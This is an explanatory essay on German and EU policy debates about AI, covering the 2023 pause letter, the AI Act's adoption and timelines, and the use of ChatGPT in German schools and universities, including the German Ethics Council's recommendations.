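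Even Gasser, who opposed a pause, conceded the first point in its favour, that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems to be always reliable, honest and harmless. Competing companies have little reason to wait for one another, and legislation is slow. The AI Act had already been a proposal for two years, and companies would have at least two more years to adapt once it passed. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher in Germany who signed the letter, says in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* that the break would give time to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules were needed. Buyx's own description fits this argument well, because slowing down is an obvious option to consider when an immature technology is already in use and experts are rushing to recommend rules for it.

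Gasser replied that nobody could enforce a worldwide moratorium and that six months would be too short to put the rules in place. He preferred to improve the technology and its safeguards together, step by step. Hoos agreed that a much longer delay was unrealistic, and considered the public debate the letter's important result. The doubts about enforcement proved justified, as the leading companies kept training models and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July. The failure of a voluntary pause does not show that a binding one would have been wrong, and someone who believes there is a serious risk of catastrophe could see it as a reason to make a pause compulsory.

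Italy's data protection authority used existing law to impose a temporary ban, and OpenAI made changes within weeks. This supports Buyx's reminder that AI was not operating in a legal vacuum, but it also shows a ban being used to regulate. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, worried more about rules that go too far. Asked in the *WISSING-Interview* why Germany did not produce such innovations, he answered that regulation must not overshoot and that Europe needed its own AI applications on a trustworthy legal basis.

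A simpler objection to the slogan is that red lines are bans. Gasser asked for "clear red lines and prohibitions" while rejecting the pause. The two positions are compatible if the technology is distinguished from its uses. A state can forbid social scoring, in which an authority rates citizens by their behaviour, and still allow companies to train the models. Buyx's remarks make the most sense when read this way. The distinction works less well for a general-purpose model, because whoever trains it does not know all the ways others will use it. If some of those uses are catastrophic and hard to police, the only practical red line may be one on training or releasing the model itself.

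### What became of the rules she expected

When Buyx told viewers that new rules were on the way, she must have been thinking mainly of the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and its proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for more bans, including on predictive policing, and for duties on the models behind generative AI.

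The experts at the Science Media Center's briefing welcomed the law but doubted its enforcement. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford pointed out that most developers of high-risk systems would certify their own compliance, using standards that industry representatives had largely written. This is a problem for Buyx's proposal that all stakeholders draw the red lines together, since companies can send the most representatives. Wachter also complained that the law made AI more laborious to use in areas such as criminal justice but did not address whether it should be used there. Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer scientist in Tübingen, found the passages on generative AI superficial. The draft required companies to document whether a model endangered democracy, but did not specify when it would count as a danger or what would follow. She knew of no German institution with the expertise and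 staff to check.

In November the German, French and Italian governments opposed binding rules for the underlying models and called for codes of conduct instead. The negotiators nevertheless agreed on binding duties on 8 December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The summary shows the public roughly where the data came from but gives people no say in how the data is used. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The law also requires labels for deepfakes and machine-readable marks in generated content,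 much as Buyx later demanded in Heilbronn.

The law's red lines, which prohibit practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, took effect first, on 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, and the European AI Office in Brussels supervises those models. A German draft law names the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, as the supervisor for much of the rest, which would answer von Luxburg's question about an institution. In Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker approves of giving companies a single point of contact at the Bundesnetzagentur.

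Under the law as adopted, the labelling duties and most of the rules on high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as decisions on welfare benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Welfare and medicine were among the fields where the council had pushed hardest for binding standards.

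## ChatGPT in schools and universities: the debate up to December 2023

At the beginning of 2023, teachers in Germany could no longer reliably tell who had written an essay. Plagiarism software looks for passages that match an existing text, and a chatbot's answer usually matches none. Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel, showed why at an online event of the German Ethics Council that December. She had an OpenAI model continue the words "Angela Merkel flew to". The model added "China" the first time and "Jerusalem" the second, although "Washington" would have been more likely. It selects each fragment of a word partly at random, weighted by patterns in its training texts, so it rarely produces the same essay twice.

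Programs that try to recognise AI-written text by its style did not solve the problem. OpenAI released one in January 2023. In the company's own tests, it caught 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written ones, so a school that relied on it would have risked accusing honest pupils. OpenAI withdrew it in July.

### Answers from Munich and Bochum

New York's school authority banned ChatGPT. In TUM's interview *ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education* (7 February 2023), Enkelejda Kasneci called the ban the wrong approach and the easy way out. She had coordinated a position paper by more than 20 researchers at TUM and Munich's other large university, LMU. The researchers expected language models to help people who had been at a disadvantage, such as learners in countries with poor schools or people whose disability makes writing difficult. Kasneci's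 team had built a tool that reads a pupil's essay and suggests improvements, such as using a consistent verb tense. A chatbot could also quiz a pupil revising at home and concentrate on the pupil's weak points, which a teacher with a full class can seldom do.

Asked about homework, Kasneci recalled that people had once feared pupils would copy everything from Wikipedia. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a teacher could find a paragraph copied from Wikipedia by searching for one of its sentences. She added that if a program can write the answers for an exam, that reflects on the quality of the exam. This is fair criticism of questions that only ask for facts, but it fails as a general rule, because pupils learn to construct an argument by constructing many simple ones, even if a machine could do it for them. Felicitas Macgilchrist, a professor of digital education in Oldenburg,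 told the December event that the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk had given GPT-4 the Bavarian school-leaving examination, and it had earned a 2, the second-best grade.

By August, Buyx's university was "very much in favor" of students and teachers using such tools, partly because they make work more efficient, according to TUM's *AI on campus* (2023). In an interview with Sommer (2025) in *Denken bleibt Pflicht* ("Thinking remains compulsory"), Simon later discussed why universities should not become preoccupied with efficiency. Efficiency is a good reason to let a chatbot draft a routine email, but a weaker reason to let it write a term paper, because the purpose of the paper is for the student to learn from working on it.

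*Didaktische und rechtliche Perspektiven auf KI-gestütztes Schreiben in der Hochschulbildung* (Salden and Leschke, 2023), published in Bochum in March, includes a legal opinion by Thomas Hoeren, a specialist in information law at the University of Münster. German copyright law protects personal intellectual creations, which only a human being can make, so software cannot be an author or co-author, even if readers prefer its text to a human one. The user can be the author if they make the essential creative decisions, either by giving the program very detailed instructions or by reworking its output. A single short instruction is normally not enough. If nobody has shaped the text in this way, it has no author in law and anyone may use it.

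A student who hands in unedited ChatGPT output has therefore not stolen it from the chatbot. Whether the student has cheated depends on the examination rules. Hoeren explained that undeclared use counts as attempted deception if the rules require students to list all aids, but not if the department permits it. A student who steers the program through forty careful instructions may own the copyright in the essay and still fail for concealing the use of ChatGPT. In the council's wide sense of authorship, which concerns responsibility for one's actions, the student is responsible for the essay in either case, including any references the chatbot invented.

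Kasneci had suggested that AI could help teachers correct schoolwork. At universities, according to Hoeren's opinion, examiners must assess the work themselves and may use software only as an aid. They also may not enter students' papers into a program that reuses them as training data, because copyright protects the papers. Weßels had built a grading program and found that it worked very well technically but was ethically and legally borderline. Macgilchrist described a possible outcome in which pupils have AI write their texts, teachers have AI grade them, and nobody writes or reads anything any more.

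Both parts of the Bochum publication advised against a complete ban and left it to universities to define what is allowed. Weßels had tried grading the process, the product and a presentation or oral examination in her own course. For the process, students had to show that they had chosen suitable tools and used them competently. She compared them to managers of a writing factory, who are responsible for production even if they don't touch the machines. The oral part can show whether students understand what they have submitted. The process mark measures how well they direct software, and it may favour those who can pay for better software. Weßels saw this danger too and wanted every learner to have access to the same advanced model. By then, Saxony-Anhalt had given all its teachers, but not its pupils, access to the paid version of ChatGPT.

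### The council's recommendations for schools

At the launch in March, Buyx left the subject of schools to Nida-Rümelin. He started from a demanding idea of education, that it should enable young people to become authors of their own lives. He said ChatGPT also forces society to consider what education is and should be, which knowledge is relevant and which abilities learners need. He thought software could replace teachers in areas such as vocabulary or arithmetic, as long as it did not harm the personal relationship between teachers and learners.

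The Deutscher Ethikrat's eleven recommendations on education, printed in its August newsletter, turn this into a graded rule. The more of teaching and learning a tool replaces, the more strictly schools should examine where they use it and what it achieves. Tools that take over single elements and demonstrably extend users' abilities or social contact are in principle less problematic than tools that replace larger parts. The council calls the first kind "narrow replacement" and cites some tutoring programs and telepresence robots as examples. It rejects replacing teachers completely and, as with doctors, does not accept a staff shortage as an excuse. Pupils need a person responsible for guiding them and evaluating their progress.

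The council says teachers need training in how to use AI, both during their studies and later. It wants this training to address the danger that software narrows the way they teach and the danger that they lose their teaching skills. It says pupils and parents should learn to use the tools as well. The council also asks for certificates to help schools choose products, more trials in everyday lessons, and access to AI tools for pupils when they study alone.

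These rules suit a vocabulary trainer better than ChatGPT. A vocabulary trainer has one function, so a school can judge how much it replaces before buying it. With ChatGPT, that depends on how it is used. Weßels showed that a pupil can ask it for a ten-question English quiz and have it wait for each answer, which is narrow replacement of the kind the council approves. The same pupil can then ask it for a finished essay, and a certificate for the product would apply to both uses alike. The essay also replaces the pupil's work, whereas the council's firmest limit concerns the replacement of teachers. The Opinion mentions homework written by ChatGPT as a reason to rethink the aims of education, but gives no rule for it.

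The council could not agree on whether schools should ever be allowed to use software that analyses classroom video and sound to estimate whether pupils are paying attention and how they feel. All members were sceptical of such monitoring, and the council considered it unjustifiable with the technology then available. Some members would not rule it out for the future if the data demonstrably improved learning and the effects on privacy and autonomy were acceptable. Others thought the effects on privacy, autonomy and fairness were unacceptable in any case and wanted it banned in schools.

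The AI Act has largely settled the dispute in favour of a ban. It prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. It makes no exception for systems that improve learning, an option some council members had wanted to keep open. Attention is a less clear case because the law mentions only emotions, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that schools may not use emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest or attention. Software that tracks a candidate's eyes during an online exam to detect forbidden notes remains legal, as long as it does not infer emotions. The ban covers only conclusions drawn from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not apply to a chatbot that concludes from a pupil's typed answers that the pupil is frustrated. The council's recommendation does not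 identify the members on either side, though Buyx later welcomed the EU's ban, according to the report on her Heilbronn lecture.

### Buyx's statement and the event of 13 December 2023

Buyx's clearest statement on schools appeared on 11 December in the German Ethics Council's *AI in the Classroom* (2023), a press release for the online event two days later. She repeated the expand-or-diminish test and applied it to pupils. She said that with AI "we can respond much more individually" to their potential for development and learning, and that it can play a sensible role in remote learning and inclusion. She added that other uses are not beneficial or "even lead to the loss of important skills", and that these need careful analysis.

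In the German original from the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023), Buyx asks whether AI expands or diminishes *menschliche Entfaltung*, or human flourishing, so her concern was with how pupils develop. The English release translates the phrase as "human authorship", which in a text about homework sounds like a question about who wrote the essay. Her known remarks from 2023 do not deal with essays, examinations or university teaching, and she was not one of the speakers at the event.

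Her hopes match the recommendations of the council, which sees particular opportunities in removing barriers of language and distance. A child who is ill at home could follow lessons through a telepresence robot, and one who has just arrived in Germany could have a worksheet translated. She did not say which skills she was worried about. Her worry is more serious in schools than in medicine, because further training can help a doctor whose skills have faded, while a pupil who has always let a chatbot structure an argument may never have learned to do it.

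Both her hope and her worry were predictions. The council recommended gathering more evidence on how AI tools affect abilities such as problem-solving, and Kasneci said in the TUM interview that researchers still needed to reach firmer conclusions about language models and learning. Testing pupils without the chatbot some months after they have used it would be a better measure of lost skills than the quality of their homework.

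Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, a theologian on the council, opened the event and introduced Simon. The international PISA study had just found German pupils performing at their lowest level since the first tests in 2000. Gräb-Schmidt said that some people had been too quick to ask whether ChatGPT had to be banned, but that it had soon become clear that "we cannot simply ban ChatGPT", because a tool does not disappear once it has entered society. She added that perhaps it should not disappear, since technologies can help, harm or do both, and generative AI might even make education fairer and more inclusive.

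Her argument against trying to keep ChatGPT out of young people's lives is convincing. Macgilchrist cited a November survey in which 68 per cent of pupils, apprentices and students in Germany said they used such tools, so a ban on using them at home would have been very hard to enforce. Schools can still exclude them from particular tasks, for instance by having pupils write an essay by hand in class. Macgilchrist also saw some sense in New York's ban, which the city had since lifted. She said it was meant to slow things down and allow a careful decision about how to respond, so that schools do not always have to react to whatever technology appears.

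Simon then said that ChatGPT added to the problems covered in the Opinion because it produces plausible, high-quality text without any relation to truth and is as easy to use as a search engine. She saw three kinds of deception. People may not realise that they are dealing with a machine, they may credit it with abilities it lacks, and they may believe false content that it has generated. A label helps mainly with the first. Macgilchrist gave an example of the second, in which a pupil asked a chatbot playing Jay Gatsby about the green light in *The Great Gatsby* and, after a long conversation, apologised for taking up so much of his time. Simon stressed that older problems, such as bias and poor data protection, remained.

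Simon's description of the systems as "pure statistics" explains why a chatbot could invent a reference, since it generates references from word patterns, as it does the rest of its text. The description is a poor guide to how often the answers are right. Weßels reported that the rate of invented content had apparently fallen from about 20 per cent in March to about 4 per cent, although such figures depend on the test. Greater accuracy makes the remaining errors harder for pupils to catch, because they have less reason to check.

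Gräb-Schmidt asked whether pupils still had to learn facts if AI could supply them. Simon's short answer was yes. Macgilchrist's classroom method also relies on pupils' existing knowledge. She recommended that pupils question the chatbot together about something they know well, such as football or Harry Potter, because they will notice the mistakes and gaps. When one of her students asked about the history of geometry, every statement in the answer was correct, but all the mathematicians it mentioned were men. A pupil has to know something about the subject already to notice such an omission.
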